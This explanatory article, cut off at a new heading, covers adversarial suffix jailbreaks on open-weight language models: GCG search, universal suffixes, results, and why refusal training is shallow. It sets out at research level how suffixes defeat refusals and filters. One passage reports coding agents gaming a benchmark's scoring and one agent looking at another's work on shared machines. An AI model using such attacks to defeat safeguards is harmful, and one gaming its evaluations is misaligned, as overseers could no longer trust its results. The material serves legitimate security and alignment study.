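# Adversarial suffix attacks on open-weight language models, and how they are catalogued

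## What is an adversarial suffix, and what does it get past?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that someone adds to the end of a request to make a language model comply when its training would normally make it refuse. The string often looks like a random run of word fragments and punctuation. A program searches for it by trying substitutions and keeping the ones that make a refusal less likely. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Zou, Wang and colleagues in July 2023, introduced the technique in its present form. The technique is especially relevant to open-weight models because the usual search uses a model's trained parameters (the weights), and anyone can download and run these models.

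### Tokens and turns

A language model takes in text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. For gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, that vocabulary has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry as the next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a continuation of *H* tokens is the product of the single steps:

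$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

A refusal and a helpful answer are both possible continuations of a prompt. Every token in the prompt, including tokens that mean nothing to a person, can change how likely each continuation is.

A chat model still only continues a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation stresses. The chat template turns separate messages into that sequence by wrapping each one in control tokens that mark who is speaking and where the turn starts and stops. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* lists the control tokens that Google reserves for its Gemma models. Other developers use different ones, and sometimes even two chat models built from the same base model differ. A model performs much worse with the wrong control tokens. After the user's last message, many templates add tokens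 that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

A suffix goes at the end of the user's message, after the request and before the control tokens that follow it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, wrote the full prompt as $P_{pre}\,\|\,X\,\|\,P_{post}$, where the attacker chooses only $X$ and cannot change the earlier conversation ($P_{pre}$) or the closing markers ($P_{post}$). The attack would be much easier if the attacker could write right up to the first word of the reply.

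### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which gives them a base model that continues whatever it receives. They then train it further on conversations, and most of the refusal behaviour comes in at this stage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the plainest recipe. The developer mixes ordinary prompts and good answers with harmful prompts and refusals, then adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

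$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over the examples. In words, training raises the probability of each token *y* of the desired reply to prompt *x*. Surprisingly little material is enough: when refusals make up about 5% of the examples, the model often responds safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. All these methods produce the model's guardrail, which is refusal behaviour stored in the same parameters as everything else the model can do.

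Guardrails hold up well against plain harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and had another language model judge the replies. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied most often, with 13% of the requests, and three models complied with none.

One of those three, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, complied with 13.7% of variants of the same requests in about sixty languages. Models also refuse harmless requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of harmless prompts that had the same form as harmful ones, though this probably overstates the problem, since human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Refusal therefore looks more like a learned tendency than a rule, strong when requests resemble the training examples and less dependable otherwise.

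Changing the training method has not solved the problem. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three models. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general capability and could still be corrected through small edits. No method achieved all three goals, and they warn against relying on current training as a defence where security matters.

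### What the suffix changes

When a user asks a chat model for something its developer has ruled out, the most probable reply opens with an apology. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix. If the attack works, the most probable reply opens with agreement, and the forbidden answer tends to follow. Zou and colleagues built their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), to find suffixes that make such an opening likely. The attack changes only the input, not the model's parameters, so the model still refuses the request without the suffix.

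An adversarial suffix is one kind of jailbreak, which is any input that makes a model produce output its guardrail should prevent. Most early jailbreaks relied on persuasion. Carlini and colleagues recall users who told ChatGPT that they were researchers and needed examples of what a model ought not to say. Writing such a prompt takes ingenuity, and a person who reads it can see the trick. A suffix doesn't need to contain an argument. If it is universal, meaning that the same string works on many different requests, the person who pastes it in doesn't need any skill.

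Prompt injection is a different attack, although people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is honest and a third party supplies text that the model wrongly treats as instructions from its user or developer. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that leaks its user's mail after a stranger sends a message containing hostile text. A string found by search could serve in either attack, but a user attacking a model has no need to be stealthy, so it matters little if the string looks bizarre.

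### Guardrails and filters

Companies that host models often add a filter, a separate program that screens inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one filter for the user's input and another that checks the answer as the model produces it. Screening the output helps because a harmful answer has to contain harmful material, however strange the input, and the paper lists GCG among the attacks this mitigates. Attackers can respond by disguising the output, so a later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation around it. To save money, it sends only flagged material to an expensive classifier.

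A suffix that defeats a model's guardrail may still be stopped by a filter in a product built on that model. With open weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to have a filter. OpenAI tells developers that in some settings they will have to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch such a filter off.

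### What the weights give an attacker

Security researchers distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Releasing the weights gives everyone white-box access.

With open weights, an attacker mainly gains the gradient, a set of derivatives that estimates how the model's output would respond to small changes in its input. With the gpt-oss vocabulary, a string of ten tokens has about two million neighbours that differ from it in a single token. A black-box attacker who wanted to compare them all would have to query the model for each one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed for text classifiers that one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate the best single change. The estimate is rough, but the attacker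 can use it to choose which changes to test.

Attackers who run a model on their own machines also avoid the safeguards of a hosted service. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, check who its customers are and patch the system when something goes wrong. It can do none of this when the attacker runs the model privately, and nobody else sees the failed attempts. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 GB of memory to run, although computing gradients takes more.

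An attacker who runs the model also controls the text around the request. They can delete the system message (the standing instructions at the top of a chat), alter the template, or write the first words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Hugging Face documents prefilling as an ordinary feature. It is useful, for example, when a program needs the answer in a fixed format.

An attacker with a private copy of an open-weight model doesn't need a suffix, because they can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how an adversary could disable some of the safety behaviour OpenAI had trained into gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

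The suffix matters for attacking copies of a model that someone else runs. An attacker can download the model, search for a suffix in private, and then use it on a company's service that runs the same model, where the attacker controls only the user's message. The developer also can't recall the weights once a weakness is discovered. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone at over three million a month.

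Many groups run the same open-weight models, so a string that works against one group's copy is a concern for the others. Public catalogues such as the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) matter because each group needs to know what others have already found.

### From altered images to suffixes

Research on adversarial suffixes grew out of earlier work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried. In one set, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

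Their tests on handwritten digits show that the effect has little to do with ordinary damage to an image. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right when heavy random noise made them barely legible. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although the changes there were far smaller. Many of the adversarial images also misled networks with a different design or different training data, an early case of what researchers now call transfer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the weakness to the largely linear way networks respond to their inputs, and showed that training on adversarial examples could reduce a network's errors.

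Text was harder to attack than images because a letter, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. Ebrahimi and colleagues handled this by representing each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, and using the gradient to estimate the effect of moving the 1. Changing the last letter of "mood" in a news item about Soweto's centenary switched a classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Human readers barely noticed such edits, and their accuracy on the altered texts fell by less than two points.

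Each of those edits was tailored to one text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a short string, or trigger, that would work on any input, by minimising the average loss over a dataset. They attached it to the start or end of the text. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy on the true cases from 89.94% to 0.55%. Triggers found on one model also worked on others. Wallace and colleagues recognised this as a security problem, because once somebody has found a trigger, anyone can use it without access to the model's parameters.

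A year later, in *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used much the same search to find prompt words that would draw out what language models had learned. With such a prompt and no further training, the model RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were favourable with 91% accuracy. The best prompts were gibberish, which showed that meaningless strings could steer a model towards correct answers as well as wrong ones.

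Models with refusal training at first seemed to resist these attacks. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two existing search methods to make a model output a few toxic words. With the added tokens placed after the question, the better method succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model with some. The researchers thought the failures could equally reflect weak attacks, because in separate tests the search methods missed working inputs that were known to exist. Altered images easily broke models that accept pictures as well as text, and the researchers conjectured that better text attacks would do the same to text-only models.

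Zou and colleagues, who included both Carlini and Nasr, published the better attack the next month. They extended the AutoPrompt search and used it to get past refusals. A single suffix got Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model Meta released that summer, to comply with 84% of 100 harmful requests that had not been used in the search.

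## How is a suffix found?

An attacker searching for a suffix needs a score that improves as the model gets closer to complying, and a way to choose which strings to try. In GCG, the score is the probability that the model's reply opens with a particular agreeing phrase. The search starts from an arbitrary string and changes one token at a time.

### The target

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Once a reply has started that way, the model will usually give the rest. They did not target the whole forbidden answer because a question usually has many possible answers, and a search for one exact wording ignores all the others, including ones the model is more likely to give. That wording would also fit only one request.

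Carlini and colleagues had relied on the same tendency a month earlier, and they point out that a short fixed opening also takes little computation to check. The attacker places the opening after the prompt and gets its probability from a single run of the model. To judge a full answer, the attacker would have to generate it first, one token at a time.

An even shorter target, such as the single word "Sure", is risky because the search might find a suffix that makes the model drop the request. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix that tells the model to disregard the request and tell a joke instead. The model is then likely to begin with "Sure", but it doesn't go on to give the forbidden answer. Restating the request in the target ties the model's agreement to that request.

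They write the objective as a loss, a number that the search tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the template, the request and the suffix, as a sequence of $n$ tokens. The $H$ tokens of the desired opening are $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$, with a star because the attacker chose them. The probability $p$ is the product of single-token probabilities given earlier, and the logarithm is the natural one. The attacker can change only the tokens at the suffix positions, a set called $\mathcal{I}$, and can put any of the $V$ entries of the vocabulary at each position. The task is therefore

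$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}}\in\{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

where $|\mathcal{I}|$ is the number of suffix positions.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the loss as the model's "surprise" at the target. A probability near 1 gives a loss near 0, and a tiny probability gives a large loss. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the loss is the sum of the losses on each token. Suppose an opening has four tokens, with probabilities 0.002, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Their product is about 0.001, so the loss is 6.9, and the first token accounts for 6.2 of that. If a suffix raised the first token's probability to 0.4 and left the others unchanged, the opening's probability would rise to 0.2 and the loss would fall to 1.6.

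The formula has the same form as the one developers minimise when they train a model to refuse. Developers adjust the model's parameters on fixed conversations until a refusal is likely, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the prompt until agreement is likely.

The loss only approximates the attacker's goal, a mismatch that *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) calls the "objective gap". A model can start as the attacker hoped and then retract what it said. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, Vicuna produced the toxic phrase and then added that it was kidding. A model can also comply with a different opening from the one in the formula. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes an earlier finding by Liao and Sun that many strings GCG discards during its search, some with a relatively high loss, do jailbreak the model. A low loss is therefore neither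 necessary nor sufficient for an attack to work, so the attacker still has to read the answers.

### Why text is hard to optimise

An attacker can change an image in small steps along the gradient, but can't do the same with a suffix, because there is no token halfway between two others. Testing every possible suffix is also infeasible. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible strings of 20 tokens. Even changing just one token in a given string allows about 640,000 alternatives. A computer that tested a hundred of them per second would need almost two hours to find the best single change, and a suffix usually needs many changes.

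*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the restriction to real tokens weakens an attack. It compares attacks on the same open-weight models with and without the restriction. Inside a model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. The paper's strongest attack that could shift those numbers slightly worked on 49% of prompts for Llama-2-7B and 72% for Qwen2.5-3B. GCG, which has to find real tokens, worked on 17% and 49%. The comparison is rough, since the first attack could alter the representation of the whole prompt and the two sets of prompts differed slightly. A person who can only type into a chat window can't use shifted embeddings.

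Earlier search methods handled real tokens badly, as Carlini and colleagues showed using tests with known solutions. They built the tests by putting up to a million different token sequences before short pieces of text and recording cases where GPT-2 produced a very improbable continuation. They then tested whether two existing search methods could find tokens that produced the same continuation. The better method passed 11.1% of the tests, or 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

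### The search loop

GCG uses the gradient to decide which of the 640,000 changes are worth testing. As in HotFlip, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the 1 in a list of zeros, which here has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If $g_{i,b}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to entry $b$ at position $i$, the estimated effect of the replacement is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx g_{i,b}-g_{i,a}$$

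A negative value means that the replacement should lower the loss. The search repeats four steps:

1. It computes the gradient for the current suffix.
2. For each position, it draws up a shortlist of the tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. It picks a random sample of single-token changes from the shortlists and runs the model on each resulting string to get the true loss.
4. It keeps the string with the lowest true loss and starts again from there.

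GCG is "greedy" because at each step it takes the best change it tested, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. AutoPrompt, its direct predecessor, picks a single position first and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws candidates from all positions. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it helped when both methods tested the same number of strings per step.

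The program has to check the true loss because the gradient is unreliable. The gradient measures the slope at the current string, but a replacement jumps to a different token. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses a related search to find tokens that make models malfunction, notes that this kind of approximation is most accurate close to the starting point. AutoPrompt and GCG compensate for the errors by testing many candidates.

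Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how large those errors are. They used GCG on the open-weight model Gemma 2 2B to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature. This goal differs from jailbreaking, but the search uses the same kind of estimate. Among the shortlisted tokens, those with the best estimates were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than those ranked lower, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large improvements. Many other useful replacements had poor estimates, and most of the worst-ranked ones were punctuation and formatting tokens.

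A GCG attack can work without the real gradient. Ciosek and colleagues replaced the gradient with a prediction that takes little compute, but still tested candidates on the true loss. With the prediction, the attack succeeded on 19.4% of HarmBench prompts for Llama-2-7B and 50.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 17.2% and 49.4% with the real gradient. These differences are well within the margin of error. Random suffixes, with no search, worked on 8.1% and 5.9% of prompts, respectively. A rough shortlist of candidates therefore appears to be good enough, as long as the program tests them on the true loss.

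### A worked example

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of six invented words: plim, dorv, teck, sarn, quob and melf. The suffix has three positions and currently reads "plim dorv teck". With this suffix, the agreeing opening has a probability of 0.001, so the loss is 6.9. There are 15 possible single-word changes. The program computes the gradient, and suppose it samples these four from its shortlists:

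| Change | Loss predicted from the gradient | True probability of the opening | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| dorv → quob | 3.9 | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| plim → sarn | 4.7 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| teck → melf | 5.5 | 0.004 | 5.5 |
| teck → sarn | 6.0 | 0.0015 | 6.5 |

GCG tests all four changes and keeps "sarn dorv teck", which makes the opening twenty times as likely as before. A program that relied only on the gradient estimate would have chosen "quob" in the second position, which halves the opening's probability.

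Suppose too that changing "dorv" to "melf" would have raised the probability to 0.05, but the gradient estimate for that change was poor. The change was not on the shortlist, so the program never tested it. The search takes the best change it has tested, which may not be the best one available.

The next round starts from "sarn dorv teck" with a new gradient, since the old estimates applied to the old string. If the second round raises the probability to 0.07 and the third to 0.2, the loss falls from 3.9 to 2.7 and then to 1.6. At 0.2, the agreeing opening may be the most likely reply, depending on how the remaining 0.8 is divided between refusals and other ways of agreeing.

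A search like this can get stuck at a string that no single tested change improves, even though changing two words together would help. Cardoso and colleagues often got quite different results when they ran GCG several times from the same starting text, because the program samples its candidates at random. In 62% of their comparisons, starting from text the model had generated gave a better result than starting from random tokens.

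One remedy is to let the program occasionally accept a worse string. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3.2-1B in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. The share of replies without a stock refusal phrase rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, but there was no clear gain when GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful. The extra exploration therefore seems to have improved the openings of the replies more than their content.

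### One suffix for many requests

A suffix found for one request may fail on the next. To get a universal suffix, the attacker scores each candidate on several requests at once. In the notation of *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), slightly simplified, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(z;\mathcal{X})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ell(x,z)$$

where $z$ is the suffix, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of requests used in the search and $\ell(x,z)$ is the earlier loss for request $x$ with that suffix attached. Each request has its own target opening, since the opening restates the request. Zou and colleagues add the losses up without dividing by the number of requests, which makes no difference to which suffix is best.

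A search might compare two candidate suffixes on two requests. The first candidate has a loss of 0.5 on the first request, where it works very well, and 6.5 on the second, where it hardly works at all, for an average of 3.5. The second candidate has losses of 2.0 and 2.4, for an average of 2.2. The search keeps the second candidate because its average is lower, although the first would be better for an attacker who cared about only the first request. Over many requests, the search therefore tends to keep suffixes that push the model towards agreeing in general, rather than ones that depend on the wording of a particular question.

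The loop is otherwise the same, but it sums the gradients as well as the losses across requests. Zou and colleagues first scale down large gradients, which limits any one request's influence on the shortlist. They also start with one request and add another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. This gave better results than using the full set from the start.

How universal a suffix is can be expressed as a probability. *SALSA* (2026) defines the violation rate of a suffix $s$ as

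$$J(s)=\mathbb{P}_{q\sim\mathcal{Q}}[\ell(f,q,s)=1]$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is a distribution of requests, $q$ is a request drawn from it and $f$ is the model. The value of $\ell$ is 1 if the model's response breaks the safety policy and 0 if it doesn't; $\ell$ is not a loss here. Researchers can't test every possible request, so they estimate the rate on a sample they kept out of the search. The estimate applies only to requests like those in the sample.

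Zou and colleagues also summed the losses over several models, and some of the resulting suffixes worked on models not used in the search.

### The results of 2023

To test GCG, Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions. The strings average 16 tokens, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. For the instructions, an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry one out, which a person sometimes had to judge. The researchers had full access to the two models they attacked, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives success rates in per cent for GCG and for AutoPrompt, the strongest of the three older methods tested.

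| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| Instruction with its own suffix | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| Universal suffix, 25 instructions used in the search | 96 | 100 | 36 | 88 |
| Universal suffix, 100 new instructions | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

The other two older methods never produced an exact string and never got above 11% on the instructions.

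AutoPrompt already got instructions past Vicuna's guardrail almost every time, so GCG had little room to do better. On Llama 2, a single GCG suffix worked on more than twice as many new instructions as an AutoPrompt suffix. In the exact-string test, GCG succeeded far more often than AutoPrompt on both models. That test measures control over the output more than jailbreaking, and its adversarial tokens made up the entire user message instead of following a request.

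On Llama 2, the universal suffix succeeded on 84% of new instructions, while suffixes made for one instruction each succeeded on 56%. This is surprising, since one would expect a tailor-made suffix to do at least as well. A plausible explanation is that adding up gradients over many requests cancels some of their errors, which improves the shortlists. A suffix made for one request might also reach a low loss without producing a real answer.

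Both models date from 2023, and the same method has done much worse in later tests. Tan and colleagues succeeded on only 4.0% of AdvBench instructions with GPT-OSS-20B, although they kept their searches small to save computing time and used a stricter judge. Even on Llama-2-7B, Ciosek and colleagues measured a success rate of 17% on HarmBench, far below the 56% of 2023. The requests and the way of counting successes were different, so a GCG success rate depends as much on the experiment as on the model.

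### What later methods changed

Researchers have since altered nearly every part of the procedure. Ciosek and colleagues used predicted gradients to produce successful suffixes 2 to 2.4 times as fast on the models where the attack worked at all. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a second language model to propose readable wording, which can get past filters that look for gibberish. The method in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* needs no gradients, only the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, and some hosted services reveal such scores.

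Methods in a fourth group train a separate model to write suffixes. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, collected suffixes that had worked and trained a generator on them. It could produce hundreds of suffixes for a new request in seconds. *SALSA* tries to learn the whole population of suffixes that work across many requests. A generator moves the compute-intensive search to the training stage, so someone who obtains a trained one can skip it. Blocking a list of known suffixes becomes less useful to a defender when new ones can be generated so quickly.

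### AI agents as designers of attacks

AI agents now improve the search methods. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex a library of more than thirty published attack methods and a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly changed a method, ran it and used the score to decide what to try next.

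One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI made for screening content. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the best method the agents designed succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with below 50% for existing methods. An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agents' method and at most 10% for existing ones, and those older figures still circulate.

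The second test was a prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The researchers took 50 harmless instructions and added untrusted text designed to make the model print a fixed word instead of doing its task. The best agent-designed methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after careful tuning. The agents had developed these methods on other, smaller models, where the goal was to force the model to output random tokens. Only the methods carried over, so an attacker still has to search for a new suffix using the gradients of the model under attack.

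Most of the improvement came from combining published techniques and tuning them. Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm, and they judged the agents' most original ideas to be ways of getting a stuck search moving again. Ordinary automated tuning also made the older methods considerably stronger. This suggests that many published comparisons understate the strength of older attacks by running them with default settings.

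The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude had run out of real improvements and started to exploit the scoring, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and by starting each search from the previous best answer. The scores improved sharply, but the gains disappeared when the researchers tested the methods on new targets. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, found within eight attempts that it could copy the target text into the starting string. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. In another run, Codex found that Claude was working on the same machines, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped the run and rewound it.

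## Why can a meaningless string stop a model from refusing?

GCG finds strings that work but doesn't show why they work. Researchers have since looked inside models and found evidence for three explanations, which could all be true at once. Refusal training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply, so a suffix only has to change those. A suffix may also weaken an internal signal that the model needs in order to refuse, or reduce the harmful request's influence at the point where the model starts its reply.

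### Shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it changes a model mainly over the first few tokens of its answers. Refusals tend to start with the same words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers tested how much such openings matter by forcing them on base models, which have had no refusal training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned that text opening with a refusal rarely goes on to grant the request. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies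 begin.

To see whether real training does this, Qi and colleagues compared two chat models with their base versions, token by token. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer *y* to each request *x*. At each position *k* in the answer, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

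The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

Suppose a base model opens with agreement half the time, and 60% of those answers go on to give harmful content, so 30% of all its answers are harmful. Training cuts the chance of an agreeing opening to 0.1% and changes nothing else. Then 0.06% of answers are harmful, which looks excellent in a test. But anyone who can force the agreeing opening still gets harmful content 60% of the time.

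Qi and colleagues prefilled the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five tokens and 57.0% with forty. A GCG suffix can lead a model to begin its reply in a similar way without prefilling.

Training is probably shallow because of the examples it uses. People who write refusals for training don't write ones that begin to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model soon stops producing harmful openings, so training can almost never penalise what would have followed them.

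Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason why safety training affects the first words of a refusal more than later ones. For each token of a refusal, the training signal for its score is proportional to $1-p$, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to the token. If the base model gives the first word a probability of 0.02, the signal is 0.98, but if it gives a later word 0.95 because the refusal is already under way, the signal is only 0.05. The researchers confirmed that base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B became much more confident after the first few tokens. However, their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, and the measured ones were nearer 0.5, so this is unlikely to be the full reason. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests that the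 parameters behind early tokens also receive training signal from many parts of the loss, because early tokens influence all later predictions.

The best evidence that shallowness helps suffixes is causal, because it comes from an experiment that tried to remove the shallowness. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples of harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through. The model's divergence from the base model then extended much deeper into its answers. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench, and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI.

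It also suggests that shallow alignment doesn't fully explain why suffixes work. After the extra training, prefilling forty tokens worked only 4.5% of the time, while suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests. If suffixes worked only by making the model start its answer with agreement, they should have failed about as often as prefilling. The comparison is a little unfair, because the new training examples closely resembled prefilled answers.

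Shallowness also depends on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of preference training on three models, and it suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form between tokens 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that they diverge strongly from the base model throughout responses to harmful requests but only slightly on ordinary requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

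### The refusal direction

Shallow alignment explains why the opening of a reply matters so much, but not how a string of gibberish changes it. To explain that, researchers have to look at the model's internal activations. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and at each layer every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation of the last token in the prompt.

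An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed way to move through that space, such as raising one coordinate by three for every four added to another. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions, so when a concept is present, the activation lies further along that concept's direction.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the instruction. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

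$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gave a candidate direction for each layer and each template token, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. The strength of the refusal signal in an activation $x$ is the component of $x$ along that direction $r$, which is $\hat r\cdot x$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Harmful prompts average (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2), so $r$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). A typical harmful prompt has a component along $\hat r$ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and a typical harmless one has 2.8. If a suffix moves the harmful prompt's activation to (6, −0.5), the component drops to 3.2. The activation now resembles a harmless prompt's along the direction that matters for refusal, though not overall.

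Arditi and colleagues tested the direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the component along $\hat r$ from every activation. Adding $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction causes refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. They don't show what the direction represents, and the researchers allow that it may represent something like "harm" or "danger".

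The same paper has much less evidence about suffixes. The researchers took one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat and ran 128 harmful instructions with that suffix, with random strings of the same length, and with nothing added. They measured how closely the last token's activation aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment stayed high with the random strings but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, but as the researchers acknowledge, this is an observation about one suffix on one small model.

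In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a far larger scale. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In each model, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced alignment with the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it. The size of this reduction also helps predict whether a suffix carries over to other requests. Most of this evidence is correlational.

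### More than one direction

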